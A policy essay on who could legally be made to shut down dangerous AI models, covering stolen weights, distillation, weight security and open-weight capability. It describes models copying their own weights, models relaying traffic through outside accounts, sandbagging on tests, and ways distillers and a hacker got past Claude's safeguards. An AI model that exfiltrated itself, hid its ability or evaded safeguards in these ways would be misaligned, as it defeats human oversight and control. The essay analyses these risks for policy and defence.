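Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They presumably did not count the LLaMA and miqu leaks because nobody broke in to get the weights.

The best documented theft since then involved source code. In May 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP offered 450 of Mistral's code repositories for about $25,000 and threatened to release them for free if nobody bought them. They contained about 5 gigabytes of code for training, fine-tuning, testing and delivering models, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Mistral confirmed that attackers had tampered with one of its software kits but said its core systems and user data were unaffected. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists training data as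 stolen too. Even at half a byte per weight, 5 gigabytes can hold only 10 billion weights, so the stolen files could not have included a large model. More Mistral code went on sale in September. Amir (2026) noted in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that it looked much like the material from May.

Outsiders also gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, they used information from a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. There is no report that the intruders copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

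### Who would have to stop a stolen copy

Suppose a thief copies an unreleased model from a lab and posts it online under a new name. An engineering firm downloads it, believing the uploader had the right to share it, and runs it for its own staff. The table shows who would be legally required to have a way to stop the stolen copies they hold, or to stop them on request.

| | SB 1047 | EU AI Act | H.R. 9917 |
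|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | No | Only if it supplies the model in the EU and the Commission requests it | No |
| Thief | Only after very extensive retraining | Only after extensive retraining and release in the EU | Only if it sells access and earns enough |
| Engineering firm | No | Only if it uses the model in a high-risk system | No |

A lab does not control stolen copies of a model it developed, so SB 1047's shutdown duty would not have covered them. But the bill did extend to harm enabled by a developer's "storage" of a model, so a lab that stored its weights carelessly could have faced a lawsuit over what a thief did with them.

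Under the EU AI Act, a stolen unreleased model may have no provider, because the lab has not placed it on the market and the thief did not develop it. If the lab already sells the model in Europe, the Commission can request a recall, but the lab can shut down only its own service.

H.R. 9917 does not list theft by a person as a covered incident. But if someone used the stolen copy in an attack that killed ten people, officials could argue that the attack was a covered incident because the lab, as developer, had not intended this conduct. The Secretary could then order "the covered entity at issue", presumably the lab, to act. If the lab stopped its own service, the thief's copy would keep running, and customers who used the model for cyber defence would lose access.

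Leaving the thief out of a shutdown duty matters little if the thief is a criminal in hiding, who would ignore the duty anyway. It matters more if a company with offices and bank accounts knowingly buys stolen weights, because a regulator could make such a company obey. The engineering firm would probably cooperate most readily of the three, since it did nothing wrong and has a business to protect, but it may not know that its copy is stolen or dangerous. A law could require holders to shut down their copy once an authority notifies them that it is stolen and dangerous, which would be fairer than penalising them for possession alone.

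### Criminal law, trade secrets and copyright

The main US computer crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who break into computers. It applies more readily to a hacker than to an employee, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that someone who is entitled to open a file does not violate the relevant part of the statute by opening it for a forbidden purpose.

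Trade secret law covers employees too. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about AI to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The case may deter others, but a stolen model could have spread anywhere in the nearly three years between the last upload and the verdict.

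Civil suits can be quicker. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets courts order people to stop using a secret and, in extraordinary circumstances, seize property without warning the defendant. But the owner has to discover the theft first, and by then the thief may have made more copies of the model. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* reported that Elon Musk's company xAI accused a researcher, Xuechen Li, of copying its secrets onto his own devices on 25 July 2025. According to the report, xAI found out 17 days later, on 11 August, during a routine review of security logs, and then demanded that he return and destroy the files.

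Trade secret law is weaker against third parties. xAI also sued OpenAI over former xAI employees OpenAI had hired. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims because, even if the employees had stolen something, xAI had sued the wrong party, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft*. xAI would also have had difficulty proving that a particular stolen file had influenced anything inside OpenAI's models, a problem described in the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*.

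Proof is easier if the defendant has the weights themselves, since an exact copy has the same digital fingerprint as the original, but it becomes harder once the holder changes them. *FALC* (2026), a paper on forensic investigation of AI systems, predicts that the main question in a theft case will be whether the suspect stole the model or legitimately trained one for a similar purpose. Investigators can compare the two sets of weights, but only if a court gives them access to the suspect's.

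The engineering firm would not be liable for using a trade secret if it had no reason to know that someone had stolen it. That changes once the firm receives a warning letter, because it then knows about the theft. The same is true of any host that receives one. For a lab that wants to stop known copies, sending letters may be more useful than suing a thief it cannot find.

Trade secret protection weakens as the weights spread, because widely known information is no longer secret. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court refused to uphold an order against posting a DVD-unlocking program, partly because the program had already spread widely. A lab could face the same argument if its model had been on BitTorrent for a month.

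Copyright law offers a faster way to remove copies from websites. US law protects a site from most copyright claims if it promptly removes material after a proper notice, so sites usually comply before anyone has decided who is right. If the uploader objects, the site can restore the file after 10 to 14 working days unless the copyright owner sues.

This process assumes that there is a copyright to enforce. US copyright requires a human author, but a training program sets a model's weights. A lab could reply that its engineers chose the data and the training method, but those choices affect the weights only indirectly, and no court has settled the question. The lab has a stronger claim over code that leaks with the weights. Removing the code does not help much, because people can write other software to run the model, as they did within days for LLaMA.

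Police can seize machines that hold stolen weights, but they have to find the machines first, and the thief may have copies in another country. Orders to hosts are likely to be more effective when the model is large. A federal court order against a thief binds anyone who knows about the order and actively helps the thief break it, which could include a cloud company that keeps the thief's account open. It is less clear whether the order would bind a host that got the weights independently from a public website.

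Most of these civil remedies were designed to protect the owner's business, and the owner normally decides whether to use them. Mistral, for example, chose not to publicly pursue the miqu leak. If a future leak put a dangerous model online, the lab might stay quiet to avoid embarrassment, and nobody else could ordinarily bring its trade secret or copyright claims. A shutdown statute should therefore give a public authority its own power to order hosts to stop hosting the model.

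### Securing the weights

Few measures work well after weights are stolen, so lawmakers put much of their effort into preventing theft. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable precautions against theft before training a covered model, including theft by "advanced persistent threats" (skilled, well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services). The EU Act's cybersecurity duty has the same purpose. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publicly describe how they secure unreleased weights against outsiders and their own staff, but it sets no minimum standard.

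*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, defines the five levels by which weight security is usually measured. Each level is based on the kind of attacker that a lab could probably keep out.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
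| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The levels are useful because "strong security" is meaningless until someone specifies the attacker. They are estimates, though, and a lab cannot prove it has reached a given level just by showing that nobody has broken in.

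Some labs promise to protect weights against crime syndicates and insiders, roughly level 3, while others have made no public commitment, according to Bengio and colleagues. Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and said they should stop most criminal groups and most employees, but it excluded the most sophisticated state attackers and insiders. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly in its 2025 safety framework, recommending level 2 for a model that could give significant help with biological weapons and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Level 2 seems low for the biological weapons risk, since a terrorist group could hire more than one hacker.

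Large weight files are easier to protect because they take longer to copy. If a lab limited outgoing traffic from the machines that store the weights to 10 megabits per second, copying a file as large as Kimi K3 would take two weeks, and the lab's security staff would have a fair chance of noticing. Anthropic announced such limits in 2025. They work less well for small models, and they do not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

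*AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls protection against the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security and proposes building protection for weights into hardware. It warns that a thief could strip out a model's safeguards and redistribute it at scale. Better security would be expensive and slow research, and a lab that paid for it alone might fall behind its competitors. This is a good reason to require a minimum level of security for the most dangerous models.

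### Reporting a theft

A quick report lets the authorities warn hosts and download sites while few copies exist, but labs do not always report breaches voluntarily. A hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023, and the company told its staff and board that April but not the public. It reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and appeared to have no government ties, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). The decision was defensible because the intruder is not believed to have reached any training data or algorithms, but a company that makes the same judgement after losing its weights could be badly wrong.

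SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft, accidental release or "escape" of weights to the Attorney General within 72 hours if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A leak from a customer, like miqu's, might have fallen outside this duty because the developer may not have controlled the customer's copy.

SB 53 sets a much higher threshold. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The committee listed this among the changes that had narrowed the bill. If a foreign intelligence service stole a lab's best model and only studied it, SB 53 would not require the lab to tell anyone.

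Waiting for an injury defeats much of the purpose of a report. By then the thief may have shared the weights widely, and the lab may never learn that its model was involved. The narrower definition spares the state many reports about minor intrusions, but the legislature could have done that by requiring a report whenever someone copies a substantial part of the weights.

H.R. 9917 would not require a report of an ordinary theft either. But signatories to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including theft of the weights, within five days.

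### Models that copy themselves

A model with access to its own weights might copy them to an outside machine without a human stealing them. OpenAI reported that, in the July incident, its models used one outside account to relay traffic and another to store data. It did not report that the models had copied their weights, and it could still deactivate the prototype. If a model had copied itself elsewhere, deactivating the original would not have stopped the copy.

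Legislators have partly anticipated that a model might remove its own weights. SB 1047's reference to "escape" would have covered this, and the EU Code's five-day deadline applies to it. H.R. 9917 treats a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control, so the lab would have to report it and the Secretary could order the lab to act. None of these provisions would enable the lab to stop a copy on someone else's server.

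The owner of a hacked server could stop a model running on it but may not know the model is there. Constructive possession requires intent, so an unwitting owner would not constructively possess the model. A strict duty on anyone whose hardware contains the weights would punish the victim of a break-in. A duty that starts when the owner receives a warning avoids this problem, but someone has to find the machine first. H.R. 9917 could help a little with finding it, because the bill lets the Secretary subpoena documents and does not limit this power to covered companies.

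A large model would be easier to find than ordinary malware because it needs expensive chips and a lot of electricity. It would probably run in a data centre, perhaps on servers it had rented with stolen payment details. The cloud company could then close the account without affecting other customers. A small model on a hijacked office computer would be much harder to notice.

If an owner could not be reached, the government might act directly. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had used court warrants to delete a spying program called PlugX from more than 4,000 American computers, most of whose owners did not know about the infection. This is a promising precedent for removing a model from machines that are running it without permission, but the FBI could rely on a self-delete command built into PlugX. Weights include no such command, so officials would need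 another way into each machine, and American warrants would not authorise them to enter computers abroad.

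## Distilled models: similar abilities in new weights

A thief who copies a model's weights has the same file as the lab that trained it. A rival can also acquire part of the model's ability without that file through distillation, which means training its own model on the original's answers. The rival's weights are new, so the lab has no stolen copy to trace or delete.

### How distillation works

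Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. The student's developer collects many prompts in an area it cares about, such as fixing software bugs. It sends them to the teacher through an ordinary API and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. It then discards the bad answers and trains the student on the rest.

At each token of the teacher's answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's choice more probable. It does this by minimising a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability, added up over all the answers. The penalty for a token is about 2.3 if the student gave the teacher's choice a probability of 0.1, and about 0.7 if it gave 0.5. After enough of these adjustments, the student also tends to answer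 new prompts much as the teacher would.

A lab can also have the teacher model grade answers, then use the scores to train its own model by trial and error. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from DeepSeek that had Claude grade answers against a rubric.

Fine-tuning starts from a copy of an existing model's weights, as when Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, while a distilled student need not contain any of its teacher's weights. A developer can also combine the two methods. In a July 2026 test described by Penligent, the company CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve the financial reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The result was a modified copy of OpenAI's model that contained none of DeepSeek's weights.

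### What passes to the student

许 reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026) that Anthropic had measured how much a student model can learn from Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the model's full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 71.8 percent for training on summaries of the reasoning. The full reasoning was therefore more useful for distillation than the summaries, but calculating how much the student gained overall would require its score before distillation.

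The gains from distillation vary between skills. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that they can be very large when a lab lacks its own training process for a skill, but that most distillation is fairly benign processing of existing data. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that distillers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models.

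A distilled model can be dangerous even if it only partly copies its teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distillation can help a student model gain dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even when the training answers contain little about either subject, because better general reasoning helps with almost every task. If this is right, a lab cannot prevent the transfer just by having its model refuse dangerous questions.

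Most of a teacher model's safeguards do not transfer to the student. The classifiers that screen requests and the checks on customers' accounts run on the lab's servers, so they are not part of the answers the student is trained on. A student could learn to refuse dangerous requests if its training data included refusals, but its developer can leave those out. In the CTGT test, the student became better at finance without a statistically significant transfer of the teacher's selective responses to sensitive prompts. That was one narrow test, and other traits sometimes transfer. VentureBeat reported on Anthropic research in which students picked up hidden traits from their teachers, some of them harmful. This effect depended on the two models sharing a base model, which rivals' models normally do not. A student's developer can add its own safeguards, but distillation does not require it to.

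### The accusations against Chinese labs

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these request-and-answer pairs to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

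In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers objected that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to technical innovations in Moonshot's Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The dates partly support their objection, because Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than four weeks in total when Kratsios spoke. That left little time to collect its answers and train on them, although a lab can do the last stages of training quickly.

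Anthropic's September report supports a broader version of the charge. It describes Moonshot distilling Claude, but mainly the Opus models and not Fable 5. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. It also saved at least some of these exchanges for training. The report gives these totals for five labs:

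| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The periods differ, so the totals can mislead. DeepSeek's traffic averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's.

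In an advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai build their models, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026). The agencies also argue that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of distilled data.

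China's foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as smears, Stan reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). The Commerce Ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's article in the state-run Global Times, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

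The ministry is right about the technique. Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate and notes that labs routinely distill their own models into cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to the fake accounts and the lack of permission, which the ministry's defence does not address. The American figures are weak in a different way, because they count exchanges without showing how much of a model's ability came from them. The dispute matters less for shutdown law than it seems to, because a student model is just as hard to stop whether or not the teacher model's developer permitted the training.

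### Whether the law treats a student as a new model

SB 1047 would have treated a student model as unrelated to its teacher. Every kind of derivative in the final bill was a changed or unchanged copy of the covered model, and a student is not a copy of its teacher. An early draft left more room for argument because it excluded only models trained "entirely independently". The final bill did require developers to test whether someone could use their model to create another covered model that might cause critical harm, but a student that was cheap to train would not have been a covered model. The CTGT student would have been a derivative of OpenAI's model if that model had been large enough, but not of DeepSeek's.

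The EU AI Act handles distillation better because it makes the developer of a student model the provider of a new model once that developer places it on the European market. The Commission could then ask the developer to withdraw the model. The one-third rule for modifiers would still apply if the developer started from someone else's open weights.

The Act's preamble also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data toward a model's total, along with other work meant to improve the model before release. This adds little. Producing or reading a token takes about two operations per active weight. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had involved 5,000 tokens and the teacher had 100 billion active weights, the total would be about 1.5 × 10^23 operations, or 1.5 percent of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The preamble does not mention the far larger amount of computing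 used to train the teacher, which probably does not count because it was not meant to improve the student.

### A $500 million teacher and a $20 million student

Suppose a lab spends $500 million on computing to develop a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. A start-up buys 100 billion tokens of the model's answers from a reseller and uses them to train a student model that is nearly as good. The start-up's computing costs $20 million, including the computing that produced the answers. The start-up sells access to the student and earns $900 million in a year.

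The start-up meets every test for a covered company in H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, except that its model falls below the bill's $100 million threshold. The start-up would therefore not have to be able to shut the student down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could not order it to do so. By contrast, at the prices SB 1047 assumed, $20 million buys about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

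If the bill counted the teacher's cost, the student's total would be $520 million, which is over the $100 million line. An official could argue that the start-up could not have developed its model without the lab's computing. But by the same argument, a spam filter that a shop trained on a thousand of the lab's answers would count as a $500 million model. Dividing the teacher's cost among customers by the tokens they bought would avoid this absurd result, but it would leave the student well below the line. If the teacher produced 100 trillion tokens for all its customers, the start-up bought 0.1 percent of them, and its share of the cost would be $500,000.

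A separate, lower threshold would work better. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the student model's own computing cost exceeded $5 million. This would have included the start-up's student model. However, distillation can be hard to prove, because the regulator must show where the training data came from, and a start-up that bought transcripts from a reseller may not know. H.R. 9917 might allow a similar rule, since it requires the Secretary to consider a model's capability when updating the definitions.

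### Why an order to the teacher's author would not help

If the government ordered the lab to shut down the teacher, the start-up's customers would notice nothing, because the student runs on its own weights. The start-up would lose only its supply of new training data. An order would have more effect if a company were secretly forwarding requests to the lab's model, as Moonshot did with Claude, because that model would be answering them.

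Holding the lab responsible for the student would be hard to justify. The lab has never held the student's weights, cannot inspect them and may have no contract with the start-up. If the start-up used fake accounts, the law would penalise the lab for failing to control a company that had defrauded it. The lab could protect itself only by limiting access to its model, which would harm its honest customers.

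A narrower duty, to prevent the copying of abilities, is easier to defend. The lab earns money from every answer it sells, including those it sells to distillers, and only the lab can see the traffic. Anthropic says its defences made it turn away meaningful revenue, covering trillions of tokens, and that the industry's incentives favour doing nothing, according to 许. A law could require reasonable precautions against large-scale extraction, much as several laws already do for theft of the weights, without making the lab responsible for stopping a student model that already exists.

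### Contracts, blocking and sanctions

Anthropic's terms of service prohibit the distillation campaigns it described, but a contract binds only the parties to it. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Even against a customer that broke its terms, a lab would normally win money or the closure of an account. It would need an unusual court order to shut down the distilled model.

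Blocking distillation has worked better. Distillers want Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic now summarises or encrypts. Moonshot got around this by saving the coded reference to the reasoning, opening a new session and prompting Claude to turn the reference back into text. For its newest models, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the conversation that precedes the reasoning and added classifiers that detect attempts to extract the reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the new methods cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent.

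This is a large reduction, but Anthropic's research found that student models benefit from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Distillers can also switch to other models, as Zhipu's staff did when Fable's safeguards frustrated their attempt to distill its hacking skills. They turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's model because they considered those less well protected. Blocking also doesn't affect student models that developers have already trained. Kratsios has suggested that such models may fall behind as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Even if they do, they will keep the abilities they have.

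The government could sanction companies that distil models without permission. Fortune (2026) noted that current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, and Lawfare doubted that the White House's April plan would deter Chinese labs. Sanctions could still stop American cloud companies from hosting a student model, which would affect more users than an order to the teacher model's developer. However, because sanctions for distillation depend on how a model was made, they would apply to a harmless translation model trained on Claude's answers but not to an equally cheap, dangerous model made without distillation.

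### Testing what a model can do

With a capability test, a regulator would not need to establish a model's origin. It would give the model a set of tasks, such as breaking into a test network or planning the production of a pathogen, and impose a shutdown duty if the model performed above a set level. The same test would apply to the start-up's student model and its teacher, whatever each had cost. The European Commission already has a similar power. It can designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk even if its training fell below the computing threshold, using criteria that include test results and the number of users.

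Cost and computing thresholds remain in use because they are simple to apply. A developer can estimate cost and computing power before training starts, but can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists. By then the weights may have leaked, or the model may have acted dangerously inside the lab. A capability test therefore cannot replace duties that begin before training.

Test results also depend on who runs the test and how hard they try. A model may do much better with additional tools or a few days of fine-tuning, and some models may score below their ability when they detect a test. Distillation can inflate scores, because a student model trained on answers to problems like those in the test may do better on it than its ability on other problems would suggest. A regulator should keep some test tasks secret and replace them often.

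Any threshold will also be somewhat arbitrary. On the hacking test that Moonshot used, a threshold of 85 percent would have exempted Kimi K3.1 Pro from a shutdown duty after the company filtered the model's training data, even though the model could still do most of the tasks. Regulators could reduce this problem by using several tests and looking more closely at any model that scores near the threshold.

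Testing every model would be impractical, since developers publish thousands of small ones. Regulators could instead test only models above a low cost threshold, and use the results to decide which need a shutdown control. If the threshold were $5 million, the start-up would have to submit its $20 million student for testing, and nobody would have to prove whose answers it had learned from. If the student did as well as its teacher on the test, the start-up would need a shutdown control, because it runs the model.

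## The cases compared: which gaps matter for catastrophic risk

In the table below, "if asked" means the European Commission has requested the measure, and "earns enough" means meeting the $500 million revenue test in H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act.

| | Who can stop the model | SB 1047 | EU AI Act | H.R. 9917 | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's own service | The lab | The lab | The lab, for EU customers, if asked | The lab, if it earns enough | New and smaller labs, under H.R. 9917 |
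| Lab's internal use | The lab | The lab | Unclear until the lab supplies the model in the EU | Unclear; nobody if the lab sells nothing | Unreleased models |
| Cloud resale | The cloud company | The lab, if it "controls" the copy | The lab, if asked | The cloud company, if it earns enough | Smaller clouds; copies on customers' machines |
| Published weights | Each holder | Nobody, for other people's copies | The publisher, if asked, but it cannot reach the copies | Hosts that earn enough | Small hosts and private copies |
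| Stolen weights | The thief and later holders | Nobody, in most cases | The lab, if it supplies the model in the EU and is asked, but it cannot reach the copies | Hosts that earn enough | Almost every stolen copy |
| Distilled models | The student's developer and other holders | The student's developer, if training was large and costly enough | The student's developer, if it supplies the model in the EU and is asked | Hosts that earn enough, if computing for the student cost over $100 million | Cheap student models |

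The table has no column for the June 2026 order against Anthropic because the order restricted who could use two models but did not require anyone to shut them down.

Many models in the last column are harmless, and many of their holders would switch off a dangerous model without any law. A gap could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, only if four conditions hold at once:

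1. The model is capable enough to cause or enable harm on that scale.
2. Its holder will not stop it, or will act too late.
3. Nobody else can stop it in time.
4. Stopping it would prevent much of the harm.

Even then, a legal duty helps only if the party it binds would obey.

### How capable open-weight models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compares models on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

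Amazon, whose researchers had reported the weakness in Claude Fable 5's safeguards, released Ergo on 1 December. Ergo is the best American open-weight model, and its score matches the one Fable 5 had reached in June. Anyone can therefore download a model about as capable overall as Fable 5, whose export the Commerce Department restricted six months ago.

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity than they are in general, and the cybersecurity gap matters more for catastrophic risk. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that the best open model for hacking was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI puts the average general lag since January 2026 at four months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated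 a cyber lag of four to seven months for the earlier GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

Some of these figures may make open models look better than they are, because developers can prepare for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Raschka notes that labs may also have better models they have not released.

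With open models a few months behind, an order against a closed model can keep an ability out of general circulation only briefly, unless open-weight developers slow down too. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and restricted it to selected defenders. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reported that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the government tests of GLM-5.2 also found that open models were only months behind.

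GLM-5.3 also weakens the argument that only data centres can run dangerous open models. It has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Compressed to half a byte per weight, it takes up 160 gigabytes and would fit on one of Nvidia's B300 chips, although compression may make it less capable. Kimi K3 barely fits on eight. A criminal group that owns a single server would not need a host to run GLM-5.3.

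### Whether anyone would stop a dangerous copy

A company that learns its copy of a model is dangerous has good reasons to act, including the threat of lawsuits and the risk to its own network. But it may not find out in time. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Ethiopia who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Anthropic and OpenAI could have closed his accounts at any time. But in more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten policy violations between them, and each time he reworded his request and carried on. He had claimed to be doing authorised security testing, which can look exactly like an attack. A shutdown duty would not have helped, because neither company knew about the attacks.

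If a criminal holds the weights, a cloud company may be able to close the account, or the police may be able to seize the machines, but the results can be temporary. In June 2026 Operation Endgame, an international police campaign, took down 106 servers and domains that criminals used to spread malicious software. Uren notes that one service the campaign had disrupted in May 2024 was back by October, and that two others returned within three and six months. He still considers the work worthwhile, because rebuilding takes criminals time and makes them trust each other less.

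A shutdown duty would change little for a careful host, which would have acted anyway, or for a criminal, who would ignore it. It matters most for a law-abiding company that doubts the danger or fears losing customers to a rival that keeps the model running. Ordering all hosts to stop at the same time removes the fear of losing customers, because rivals have to stop too.

### Help with a biological weapon

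Suppose someone with basic laboratory training downloads an open-weight model and uses it for six months to plan and troubleshoot the production of a dangerous pathogen.

The evidence that a model could help someone carry out a biological attack has become stronger. In an exercise that RAND published in January 2024, teams planning biological attacks with a chatbot did no better than teams using only the internet. But by May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give novices significant help, so it added safeguards. Open models have since passed Opus 4 in general ability. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, rates GLM-5.2 as similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out seven months after Opus 4. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks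 and refused none of the tasks that had possible harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Making a weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill, so success on a test does not show that a beginner could make one. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet seen catastrophic misuse of open-weight models on a wide scale, but argue that this should not count as evidence of safety. Their caution is reasonable here, because a single successful attempt could kill a very large number of people.

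A shutdown duty would be a poor remedy, however. The attacker has a private copy that nobody else knows about, and will not shut it down. If the attacker used a host, the host could close the account, but it might not notice the misuse because the questions could look like ordinary biology. Even a successful shutdown would not remove the advice the attacker had already written down. A shutdown in the second month would deprive the attacker of four months of troubleshooting, which might matter a great deal, but one in the sixth month would achieve almost nothing.

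Measures that apply before release or to the physical steps of an attack are more useful. A developer can keep dangerous biology out of the training data, and companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their customers' orders. A shutdown order to hosts is still worth having because it would make the model harder for the next attacker to use, but it should not be the main protection.

### A large cyberattack

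A shutdown is more useful against a cyberattack because an AI agent needs the model for every new step. Suppose a criminal group runs GLM-5.3 on rented servers and breaks into 40 hospitals a day from a list of 1,000. If each break-in costs $2 million, the full attack would take 25 days and cause $2 billion in damage. If an order to the cloud company stops the model after five days, the damage is $400 million and the other 800 hospitals are unharmed. The group may then need a week to set up elsewhere, giving the hospitals time to fix the flaw it was exploiting.

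This assumes that the model could run such an attack. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours for a human expert. GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11, even though the network had no active defenders. However, GLM-5.3 is stronger, and a human could help it past the difficult steps. Cost would not be much of an obstacle, since a long attempt with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46.

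By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model, according to Blanco, citing the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of reported attacks counts against predictions of immediate catastrophe, but victims often do not know which model an attacker used, and a month is a short time for a large criminal operation.

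The order to the cloud company would not affect a copy of GLM-5.3 that the group ran on its own server, and the police would have to find the machine. H.R. 9917 also does not cover many of the cloud companies that could help. Of the gaps created by published weights, this gap in cloud coverage is the most useful for lawmakers to close, because the companies are easy to identify, they can stop the model quickly, and most would obey.

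### A model acting against its operator

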